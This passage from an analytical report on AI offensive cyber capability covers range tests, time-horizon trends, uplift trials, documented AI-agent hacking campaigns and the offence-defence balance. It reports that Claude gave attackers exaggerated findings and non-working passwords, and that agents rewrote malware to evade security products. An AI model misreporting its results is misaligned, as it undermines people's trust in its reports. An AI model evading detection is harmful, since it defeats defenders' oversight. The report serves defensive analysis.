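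The simulated network was also small, with no real employees, none of the forgotten old machines that companies accumulate, and no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on to manage logins. An intruder in a real network can deceive people and exploit old machines, but also has more to search and more ways to get lost. It isn't clear which network an agent would find easier.

The biggest gap in the tests is that no person or AI system investigated or responded to alerts, so the runs can't show whether an agent would have stayed hidden. That is realistic for many small firms, though. If an agent entered the engineering firm at six on a Friday evening, the administrator would still be at home when it finished. It would take until mid-morning on Saturday at the speed of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, or until around lunchtime on Sunday at GPT-6 Astra's speed.

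AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could improve them. That is fair for this network, but a single range can't show that the models would do at least as well on others. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run but failed in about two of every five attempts at Irregular's simulated operations.

The NCSC responded on the day AISI published. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that the leading models' progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation. That argument is reasonable despite the unintended foothold, since organisations should already plan for intruders who get past their outer defences.

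### Time horizons

The number of steps in a range depends on how the designers divided the work, so results from different ranges are hard to compare. A time horizon puts different tasks on one scale by using the time a skilled person would need for each. AISI estimates horizons from short, self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The longest task takes 12 hours.

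The calculation begins with a model's success rate on tasks of each length. Success usually becomes less likely as tasks get longer, so researchers fit a falling curve to the results and read off the length at which it crosses a chosen success rate. A common choice is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the time an expert needs, *h* is the length at which the model has an even chance, and β sets how quickly success falls. Suppose *h* is 64 minutes and β is 1. The model then has a 50 percent chance at a 64-minute task and an 80 percent chance at a 16-minute one. Its time horizon is either 64 or 16 minutes, depending on the success rate, so a horizon means little without one.

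AISI usually reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The model can still fail at some shorter tasks and succeed at some longer ones, because some tasks that people do quickly are hard for AI models, and some that take people longer are easy for them.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. If a horizon doubles every *d* months, then over a year it grows by a factor of

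2^(12/d)

which is about 2.8 for a doubling time of eight months and 5.9 for 4.7 months. Starting from 16 minutes, the slower rate leads to tasks of about 45 minutes after a year and the faster one to about 94 minutes. After two years the difference is much larger, at 8 times the original length compared with about 34 times. A government that planned its defences around the November estimate would soon have been badly behind.

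The estimate is based on few models, but no single one accounts for it. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, has collected similar data on software engineering, from which AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months. Software engineering is a different but related skill, so the agreement makes it less likely that the trend is peculiar to AISI's tasks.

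Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Six tasks in the set take an expert more than eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit. A horizon is the task length at which a model's success drops below the chosen rate, and these tasks were too short to show where that happens. AISI couldn't tell whether the two models had made an isolated jump or begun a faster trend.

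The token limit makes the doubling times harder to interpret. AISI chose a low limit so that it could compare models over several years. Without it, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them. But the limit probably hides part of the growth, because newer models gain more from large budgets. If it lowered every model's horizon in the same proportion, it wouldn't affect the doubling time.

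A model that succeeds at long, self-contained tasks also won't necessarily succeed at taking over a network. Mythos Preview never failed at the tasks of more than eight hours, but it finished The Last Ones, which takes an expert 14 to 20 hours, in only six of ten attempts, even with a far larger token budget. The extra length may explain part of the difference. Network attacks are probably also harder because they combine many kinds of work and require the agent to apply what it learns in one place to another, a point where long sequences of steps often fail.

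### Repeated attempts

An attacker may not need a reliable agent. If an agent succeeds with probability *q* in each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^k

In April, Mythos Preview took over the network in The Last Ones in 30 percent of its attempts. At that rate, an agent would have about an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. AISI restores the network on a cyber range after each run, so the agent starts afresh. The calculation applies to a real network only if nobody notices the failed attempts.

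Suppose instead that each failed attempt has a 50 percent chance of alerting a defender, who then shuts the attacker out for good. The attacker's chance of succeeding within five attempts falls to about 46 percent. If every failure leads to a shutout, the attacker gets only one attempt, with a 30 percent chance of success. These figures assume that the defender never stops an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. If the defender also stops half of those, the 46 percent falls to about 23 percent.

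An attacker who will accept any victim can avoid this problem by trying five companies once each. If the companies are equally vulnerable, the chance of at least one success is again about 83 percent, and an alarm at one won't necessarily alert the other four. A spy who wants one company's drawings can't switch to other companies. Detection therefore protects a particular target much better than it protects companies as a group, unless defenders quickly tell each other what they have seen.

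### Automated and active defences

Most of the published evidence concerns automated defences, which follow set rules, for example by blocking a program that looks harmful. An active defender investigates alerts, works out where the intruder is and changes the network, perhaps by disconnecting a computer or cancelling a stolen password.

In Zero Energy, the Astra models succeeded even though protective software was running on the machines. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of cyber ranges, also included such defences. Its agents completed only some of the tasks, but they exploited web applications, moved through networks resembling those of real companies, and altered their attack code to get past the defences on individual machines. They also found vulnerabilities that were not part of the benchmark. Automatic protection evidently doesn't stop every agent, and an agent that reads the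 result of a failed attempt can sometimes adapt.

Irregular's evasion tests suggest that models are improving more slowly at avoiding detection than at breaking in. But if nobody responds to alarms on a cyber range, an agent can set one off and still succeed.

How much an active defender would help depends largely on speed. Suppose a security team takes a median of *m* hours to notice an intruder and is equally likely to do so in any hour. The chance that an attack lasting *T* hours ends before the team notices is

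2^(−T/m)

If a security team takes a median of 24 hours to detect an attack, an attack lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would finish unnoticed about 29 percent of the time. One lasting 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, would finish unnoticed about 64 percent of the time, so the faster model would be more dangerous even if it were no stealthier. If the team's median detection time were four hours, only about 7 percent of the faster attacks would finish unnoticed.

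Real detection is less regular than this. An agent could work slowly to attract less attention, or make so much noise that a competent team would find it within minutes. The runs on Zero Energy don't show which is more typical, because the agents had no reason to avoid detection. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges. To learn much from these defences, it will have to tell the agents that someone may be watching, and count a run as a failure if the defenders remove the intruder in time.

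## Who attacks with AI, and what they have achieved

Spies, criminals and at least one political activist have used AI agents to break into real organisations. In autumn 2026, one hacker's agents, working with almost no supervision, broke into the websites of more than 100 companies. There is less evidence on whether complete beginners can do the same, and very little on whether AI has increased the total damage from cyberattacks.

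### What chatbots did for beginners

AISI commissioned a trial to find out how much AI helps people who aren't expert hackers. Researchers call this *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than without it. RAND, a non-profit research institute, ran the trial from September 2025 to January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

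The 157 participants included novices and people with a technical background. Half, chosen at random, could use leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the control groups worked without AI. The tasks covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Three were complete multi-step attacks.

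Almost no participants completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Most of the estimated effects of AI on completing a whole attack were statistically insignificant, so chance alone could plausibly have produced them.

The trial was also too small to rule out a large benefit. If two groups of *n* people have the same true completion rate *p*, the gap between their observed rates has a standard error of

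√(2p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose that half of the participants were novices, about 39 in each group, and that 40 percent of these novices could finish the easiest attack. The standard error of the difference between the groups would then be about 11 points, and chance alone would produce a gap of more than 22 points in about one trial in twenty. With these invented figures, an observed gain of 18 points would be compatible with no benefit or with a true gain of almost 40 points.

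The novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI mainly gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than helping equally with every task. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, but these differences were not statistically significant either. The speeds are also hard to interpret because they exclude everyone who failed. If AI helped some slow participants finish who would otherwise have failed, their times would make it look less useful than it was.

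Half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse a request, and 40 percent of those needed three or more follow-ups. Safeguards therefore added considerable work for about one in five AI users.

The hint that novices benefit most conflicts with the results of a hacking contest with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker outcomes for less-skilled ones. A contest is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because the teams that used AI may have differed from the rest in other ways. Both results could be right, since a chatbot can teach a beginner the basics, but a beginner who sends an agent in the wrong direction may not notice.

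### What agents did with the same challenges

In April 2026, RAND researchers gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers included no real knowledge of hacking in their instructions and stepped in only when a program stopped responding.

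The models were newer than those in the trial, and they now acted as agents. In the trial, participants had to understand a chatbot's advice, carry it out and describe the result, and could make a mistake at each step. RAND did not vary the model and the set-up separately, so it is unclear from its results which mattered more. At least one run was also easier than a fresh start, because the model saved time by using what a different model had left behind on the target.

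Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve the challenges. No novices took part in the follow-up, but the inference is a good one because the researchers used none of their expertise. They also expect novices to be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already.

These challenges leave out much of what a real attack requires. The designers had made sure that each challenge had a solution, finding a flag confirmed that the agent had succeeded, and nobody was defending the systems. A beginner who wanted to rob the engineering firm would have to find it, recognise which of its files were worth money, avoid detection, and collect a payment without being traced by the police. Sperisen and colleagues add that tests of attack alone can't measure how much AI is helping defenders, and they want future tests to include people defending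 the systems.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. During a ten-day investigation, it banned the accounts, notified victims and contacted the authorities.

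Claude surveyed the targets, found vulnerabilities and wrote exploits for them, collected passwords, moved between machines and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People chose the targets and decided when to start exploiting a flaw, when to use stolen passwords and which data to take. Anthropic estimates that each campaign needed perhaps four to six such decisions.

Anthropic estimates from the pace, number and pattern of Claude's requests that it did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The figure depends on how one measures work. In one example from the report, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes on review and approval. In another, Claude worked on a database for 2 to 6 hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes. People's share of the time in these examples was about 1 to 14 percent. But those minutes included the decision to attack,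 so a small share of the time doesn't mean a small share of the responsibility or skill.

Claude also gave the group false results. It exaggerated its findings, reported passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check every result, and Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Yu and colleagues found the same problem in all three of the hacking systems they tested together.

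According to AI CERTs, some researchers urged caution about Anthropic's account because there was so little independent validation. The complaint is fair, since Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other security teams could have looked for in their own records. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers and their methods, lists the campaign but describes the group only as "likely" China-linked, and its entry shows no independent evidence.

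Anthropic's account is most reliable on what Claude did, because the company could read the requests and replies. It is less reliable on who gave the orders, because Anthropic published no evidence for that. It is also less reliable on the damage, because Anthropic could see what Claude handled but not what the spies later did with it. The company has since disclosed more, including technical traces for several groups in its September 2026 report.

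### A zero-day that AI may have found

The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers who used AI to survey targets, deceive people and write malicious software faster. In May, Google reported a new kind of case, in which several well-known criminal groups planning to attack many organisations at once had an exploit for a zero-day in a popular tool for managing computers through a web browser. Google believed that the groups had developed the exploit with AI.

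The exploit let someone who already had a valid password skip the second login check. Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker and says it may have stopped the groups before they used the exploit, so there is no known damage.

Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though it did not think the model was its own Gemini. The exploit contained many textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, both typical of text from a language model. This is good evidence that a model wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a criminal could have found it unaided and then asked a model to write the code. Google's other argument is that the flaw was a logic error, which fuzzers tend to miss and language models are increasingly good at finding, but people find such errors too. By September, the news site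 SiliconANGLE was calling this the first confirmed case of criminals building a working zero-day exploit with AI, a stronger claim than Google had made in May.

Google also described a North Korean group that sent a model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. Google thinks managing so many exploits would be impractical without AI. The group's use of a model is better documented than the criminals', but Google did not link that use to any particular victim.

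### Agents left to work alone

On July 30, 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker who had set up an agent based on the open-weight model DeepSeek. According to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, the hacker sent the agent one instruction and left it to work. The agent decided that few machines running its first choice of software were vulnerable, so it compared ten other product families and picked a more promising one.

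The agent therefore chose targets and started attacks by itself, but Unit 42 attributes the confirmed damage to exploitation the hacker carried out manually, so the case is poor evidence of an autonomous break-in.

In September, Google reported a more successful operation, which its incident-response business, Mandiant, had investigated. The attack took place in the second quarter of 2026, and the attacker was probably after money. The attacker broke into an organisation's cloud computers, then used a programming chatbot and written instructions to assemble a team of agents there. The agents searched for vulnerable systems, collected passwords and other login details, fixed their own errors and changed network addresses without continuous human input. CyberInsider reports that the attacker built and launched the operation in less than six hours and compromised thousands of login credentials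 belonging to other organisations.

This is better evidence than the style of a program because Mandiant examined the attack during an incident investigation. The techniques were not new. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) notes that the traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's addresses. Google has not said how much the stolen logins were worth or how many the attacker used.

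Google also found an exposed server whose operator used agents to collect and test login details. The server held more than 23,800 passwords, access keys and similar secrets. A China-linked espionage group tried to build an agent for surveying networks but did not complete it.

### Anthropic's September 2026 report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes spies, criminals and an activist who all used Claude to attack several organisations at a time.

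| Attacker | What Claude did | What people did | Reported damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Ran deceptive email campaigns, sorted stolen data, rebuilt malicious programs that security products had detected | Chose targets and refined the agents' instructions | Mail from at least eight organisations, and over 300,000 national identity records |
| Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters | Searched for exposed logins, explored victims' systems, copied data | Set general goals and demanded payment | Over a terabyte from one technology provider, and data on about 200 customers of another company |
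| Chinese-speaking espionage group | Looked for vulnerabilities, wrote and tested exploits, surveyed government networks | Built the system and took part in intrusions | Students' data from an education company, and citizens' records from a government agency |
| French-speaking activist | Surveyed targets, helped write an exploit, built a search engine for stolen personal data | Chose political targets and published the data | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets, and 12 to 26 gigabytes of data |
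| Russian-speaking criminal | Tested and attacked many targets in parallel | Set the targets and sought payment | About 26 gigabytes from one victim, and access keys from an AI company |

Some of the attacks were fast. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another intrusion, agents did nearly all the work of copying login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. The Russian espionage group's agents watched for signs that security products had detected the group's programs, then changed the programs until they were no longer detected. In the past, getting around a new detection rule would have taken the group days of skilled work.

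The cases only partly support Anthropic's conclusion that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". They are better evidence that AI lets a skilled person do the work of a team than that it turns a beginner into an expert. Five years ago, one activist would probably have needed several collaborators to break into 14 organisations and build a searchable database of tens of millions of records. Two members of the Chinese-speaking group were studying computing at a university, and one of them had been an intern at a security company. The Russian group's methods and targets matched those of an experienced state espionage group. These people knew what they wanted and how to judge the results, unlike the novices in RAND's trial.

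Anthropic says none of the operations depended on an entirely new kind of attack, although the activist exploited a previously undocumented flaw at four or more websites, and the Chinese-speaking group found more than a dozen possible zero-day flaws in one month. Anthropic also warns that more autonomous attacks are not necessarily more harmful, because people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

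Anthropic found no attacks that used its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes, and credits their safeguards. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the public could not use Fable 5 until June, the report's period ended in August, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

WDBO notes that the report appeared while Anthropic was planning its share offering. A company in that position could benefit from showing how powerful its models are and how well it polices them. But Anthropic also had reason to keep quiet about customers who used its product to steal millions of payment card records, so its motives don't clearly favour exaggeration.

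### A hundred break-ins for $5,000

The best-documented autonomous campaign was discovered because the hacker was careless. In early October 2026 Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, was looking for exposed copies of an open-source program for running AI agents. Criminals were using about two dozen copies, and he could watch the agents at work. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the most active of them.

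From September 25, a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to attack online shops and company websites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. Within about three weeks the agents, apparently using a mixture of DeepSeek and Claude Code, had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and had succeeded with those of more than 100 companies. In one case they found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched public records for related systems and found a control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they could run commands on its server.

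A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. A hundred of them therefore represent some 2,300 hours of work, more than a year of full-time labour for one person, before counting the failures. Fagerland put the cost of the AI at about $5,000, which is roughly $4 per attempt and $50 per success. In general, if an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *q*, an attacker breaks even when the average successful break-in is worth

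v = c/q

An attack that costs $50 can be worthwhile even against a small firm's website. The $50 doesn't include the hacker's own time or the work of turning access into money, which Hughes and colleagues consider the harder part of cybercrime.

Reuters identified victims from the hacker's records and contacted them. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information. The appliance maker SharkNinja said the hack had affected a separate site that held only product support information. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a report about a website that an outside supplier runs for it. Two smaller businesses confirmed that they had been hacked. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took.

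These replies make the campaign much harder to dismiss than the 2025 campaign, for which Anthropic identified no victims. They don't confirm all 100 break-ins, and agents sometimes report successes that never happened. But even if half the reports were false, each success would have cost only about $100. The damage is more uncertain, and may have been small at many of the sites.

Other criminals stole more. One of those Fagerland watched stole a large collection of credit card data, and another tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. The Israeli company Gambit Security documented a separate series of attacks in which agents helped break into 25 companies and steal at least 600,000 credit card records. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that attackers broke into the accounts of 1.4 percent of users of OpenCode, a programming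 platform, and that some lost as much as $1,700. OpenCode's founder blamed an autonomous AI model that had been attacking its systems for 48 hours.

### Attacks on unpatched machines

In November 2026 Google announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". Its researchers had found an exposed server with a system that identified which vulnerabilities newly released patches fixed, wrote exploits for them and attacked computers that did not yet have the patches. Brumley and colleagues had automated patch analysis in 2008, but this system could also attack real targets without a person directing each step.

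Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, reports that the server also held data stolen from victims. Some attacks therefore very likely succeeded, but Google did not say how many, or whether the system had taken the data without help. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Some of the system's exploits failed, and the operator still had to build the system and decide what it was for.

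Otto (2026) adds in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the tools sacrificed stealth for speed and left traces that were easy to spot. Irregular saw a similar pattern in its tests of GPT-6 Astra.

Whether this was the first fully automated attack depends on the definition. Anthropic claimed in 2025 to have documented the first large attack that ran largely without people, though people still approved the main steps. Fagerland described complete intrusions without human help in October, a month before Google's announcement. Google had said in September that it had not seen anyone use a system that both found and exploited zero-days on its own against real targets. The system it found in November is consistent with that statement, because it attacked known vulnerabilities. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence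 group, said that most attackers "are still going after known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale", which is a particular problem for firms that take two months to install a patch.

### Why the records are skewed

An AI company can read what its customers ask its models to do, but it can't see what people do on a competitor's service or with open-weight models on their own machines. Google suspects that one China-linked group installed open-weight models on computers the group had already broken into, which would have kept its requests away from any AI company's monitoring. Cautious attackers have good reason to avoid monitoring this way, so company reports probably miss many of the most capable attackers.

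Outside researchers have a similar problem, because their discoveries overrepresent people who make mistakes. Fagerland found his criminals, and Google found two of its systems, because someone had left a server open to the internet. These discoveries are still valuable because they don't depend on an AI company's account of its customers.

Victims usually can't tell whether an attacker used AI. The engineering firm's logs might show that someone tried 40 passwords and copied a folder of drawings, but the commands would look the same whether a person, an ordinary script or an AI agent sent them. Speed suggests automation, but not AI in particular. Attackers also often use standard security tools, as the espionage group did in 2025. Unless investigators recover the attacker's instructions or an AI company recognises the activity, an AI attack may enter the statistics as an ordinary one.

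Companies publish their most striking cases. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse". *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is a better guide to ordinary misuse. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to develop malicious software, and a similar share had used it to disguise programs or data. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, had used it to move from machine to machine inside a network. Talos, the threat research group at the networking company Cisco, also found people using AI to write malicious software and expand criminal operations, and their skill varied widely.

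Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk from 0 to 100. The share with a medium score or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The scores count both potential and actual consequences. The 832 accounts include only banned accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail to classify the methods. The rise is evidence that attackers were asking for more dangerous help, but it doesn't measure how much damage they did.

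Better detection can make any count of AI attacks rise. If attackers carry out *N* attacks and companies recognise a share *d* of them, the number of reported attacks is

R = dN

Suppose there are 1,000 attacks a year, and companies go from recognising 3 percent of them to recognising 6 percent. Reports then double from 30 to 60, although the number of attacks hasn't changed. Reports may also fall while attacks increase, if attackers move to models that nobody monitors.

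### Whether total harm has risen

Incident-response companies keep some of the best records of serious break-ins, since victims call them in to investigate. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations during 2025. According to a Particle News summary, 32 percent of intrusions began with an exploited software flaw, while the share that began with deceptive email had fallen to 6 percent. Intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, longer than the year before.

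These figures are a poor measure of total harm, because the number of attacks could double without changing any of the percentages. The longer stays came from stealthy campaigns against equipment such as firewalls, whereas the agents that Google found in 2026 were fast and noisy. This suggests that such agents did not dominate Mandiant's cases in 2025, but most of the large autonomous campaigns came later.

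Insurers cover many companies, so a sharp rise in harm from cyberattacks should eventually raise their prices. Claims Journal reported in an October 2026 headline that cyber insurance prices were down and risks were up. Prices are an imperfect guide, because competition can lower them even as losses grow, and the prices of policies bought earlier in the year could not reflect the autumn's attacks. Neither Garrity nor Hughes and colleagues had found signs of a surge in hacking by mid-2026.

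Google reported in November that criminals had used stolen access to companies' cloud accounts to run AI models, leaving some victims with more than $100,000 in charges in a single day. In the worst cases, the total reached $1 million. This kind of loss is new and exists only because AI is expensive to run, but it is a small part of what cybercrime costs.

Without reliable totals, some researchers estimate the harm from its components. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) presents nine models of different attacks and asks how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage results. In its simplest form, the expected harm is

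H = A × f × q × L

where *A* is the number of attackers, *f* is the number of attempts each one makes, *q* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *L* is the average loss from a success. Because the factors multiply, an increase of only 20 percent in each would roughly double the total. The factors can also move in opposite directions. The hacker behind the October campaign made far more attempts than one person could have made by hand, but if cheap agents draw attackers towards small websites with little worth stealing, the average loss will fall.

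Human experts and language models simulating experts supplied the numbers in these models by estimating how an AI system's benchmark scores would affect each factor. One of the two benchmarks was Cybench, which no longer distinguishes between the strongest systems. The estimates can show which assumptions matter most, but confirming the estimates would require counts of real losses.

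## Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

AI has so far helped defenders find flaws much faster than they can fix them. A large software maker that repairs its own code can probably stay ahead of attackers who use similar models. A hospital or small firm that installs patches late is in more danger than before, because an exploit may now appear within days of a patch's release.

Researchers call the relative advantage of the two sides the *offence-defence balance*. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a shift towards offence makes harm more likely or more severe, and a shift towards defence does the reverse. The term comes from the study of war, where a rule of thumb holds that an invader needs three times as many soldiers as the defender. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that many people think attackers have the advantage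 in hacking, but scholars have not reached a consensus. This is partly because the balance can refer to what each side spends, how much damage attacks do, or how often attacks happen, and these measures can conflict. For example, a country might suffer fewer break-ins only because its companies had doubled their security budgets.

### What each side has in its favour

An attacker needs only one way into a system, while a defender has to close them all. Attackers also choose the victim and the moment, and they can tolerate failure. A defender's mistakes have worse consequences. If a hasty patch breaks an engineering firm's file server, the staff can't work. Defenders therefore have to test their changes, and in a large organisation they may also need several people's approval.

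Defenders have the advantage of controlling the network. They can switch off unused services, watch for strange behaviour, and keep backups that limit the damage. An intruder who gets in still has to gain privileges and reach the data, and defenders may notice at any stage.

Software makers have further advantages. They own the code and can test it before release, when its flaws can't yet hurt anyone. They can also fix a flaw for every user with one patch, whereas an attacker has to break into each victim separately.

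Lohn collected nine arguments for each side, considered how AI might affect them, and found no single answer. Cheap agents let attackers keep trying after more failed attempts, but they also let software makers examine every file before each release. Much depends on whether defenders use their opportunities, since the ability to test code only helps makers that do the testing.

### When both sides search harder

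Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that the balance can shift from offence to defence as both sides invest more. Murphy and Stone (2025) explain the reasoning in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. When neither side searches much, an attacker who finds a flaw has probably found one that the defender missed. But a program that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who searches hard enough can find them all.

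A simple calculation shows the turning point. Suppose that a program has *N* flaws, that each side finds any given flaw with probability *p*, independently of the other, and that the defender immediately fixes whatever it finds. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker has found is

E = N × p × (1 − p)

Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. If each side has a 10 percent chance of finding any given flaw, the attacker finds an average of 9 that the defender misses. That average rises to 25 if the chance is 50 percent, and falls back to 9 if it is 90 percent. More searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. But the defender has to find nearly every flaw, because one may be enough for an attacker. Even if each side has a 99 percent chance of finding each flaw, the attacker has about a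 63 percent chance of finding at least one that the defender missed. At 99.9 percent, that chance falls to just under 10 percent.

Attackers and defenders who use similar models will often find the same flaws, so the assumption that they search independently is probably too pessimistic. This overlap helps whoever searches first, which is the best theoretical argument for giving defenders a head start.

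The other assumptions are too optimistic, because defenders don't fix flaws immediately and programs change. Murphy and Stone point out that new features and fixes for old flaws can both introduce new ones. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports that AI coding tools are adding to the backlog of unresolved security problems and to the work of keeping components up to date. If programmers use AI to write flawed code as fast as defenders use it to repair old code, the stage that favours defence may never arrive.

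### The race to install a patch

Even a defender who finds every flaw has to get the patches installed. Suppose that administrators patch half of the remaining machines every *h* days. The share still exposed *t* days after the patch comes out is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

If an exploit appears on day *T*, the average machine is exposed to it for a further

D = ∫_T^∞ S(t) dt = (h / ln 2) × 2^(−T/h)

days. This average includes the machines that were safe before the exploit appeared, which count as zero.

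| Exploit appears | Time to patch half the remaining machines | Machines exposed that day | Later exposure per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 30 days | 20 days | 35% | About 10 days |
| After 1 day | 20 days | 97% | About 28 days |
| After 1 day | 5 days | 87% | About 6 days |

The faster exploit nearly triples the exposure, even though patching is no slower. To bring exposure back to 10 days, administrators would have to patch half the remaining machines in just under eight days instead of 20.

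The figures are invented. The calculation assumes that administrators patch at a steady rate and eventually reach every machine, that nobody has the exploit before day *T*, and that attackers can use it freely from then on. It also treats every day of exposure as equally dangerous. Still, twenty days is not an implausible speed. At that speed, 38 percent of machines have the patch after two weeks, and Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within that time.

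Garrity's median delay for early 2026 was 80 days, so an exploit on the first day is not yet typical. But the patch-analysing system that Google found in November shows that some attackers are already trying to shorten that delay.

Attackers may not have to wait for the patch. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can build exploits from public clues about a flaw while an open-source project is still trying to keep it secret. If an exploit appeared ten days before the patch, the average exposure would be about 39 days. Installing the patch quickly could not shorten the first ten days, so open-source projects would also have to release fixes faster.

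### The AI Cyber Challenge

The best controlled test of automated defence is the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. They examined real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws, most modelled on old ones. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. A patch earned up to six points and a proof of concept up to two. Zhang and colleagues explain that the organisers based the scores on how much work a result would save a developer.

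ARPA-H, the US health research agency that helped run the contest, reports in *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent). DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives 77 and 61 percent because it counts 70 known flaws. The organisers excluded five projects from scoring, which may explain the difference. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and wrote patches for 11 of them, all in Java programs. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152.

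No single system did this well. Team Atlanta's Atlantis won with 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to reliability. Three systems largely stopped contributing partway through. After a crash, one of them produced nothing but proofs of concept for a single flaw, more than 1,200 in total.

Most teams' patches were right more than 75 percent of the time, but two teams' were right only 32 and 23 percent of the time. Under the rules, a team lost only 6 percent of its points on a challenge if half its submissions were wrong, but a maintainer who received as many bad patches as good ones would have to check them all.

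DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) presented the finished systems as free for anyone to adopt. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found that all seven were largely unusable outside their original teams because they depended on contest infrastructure that no longer existed. Defenders therefore needed more than the published code to use them. After adapting Atlantis, one of the seven, to run elsewhere, the researchers used it to find ten previously unknown bugs, three of them serious, in eight projects.

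### Flaws found and flaws fixed

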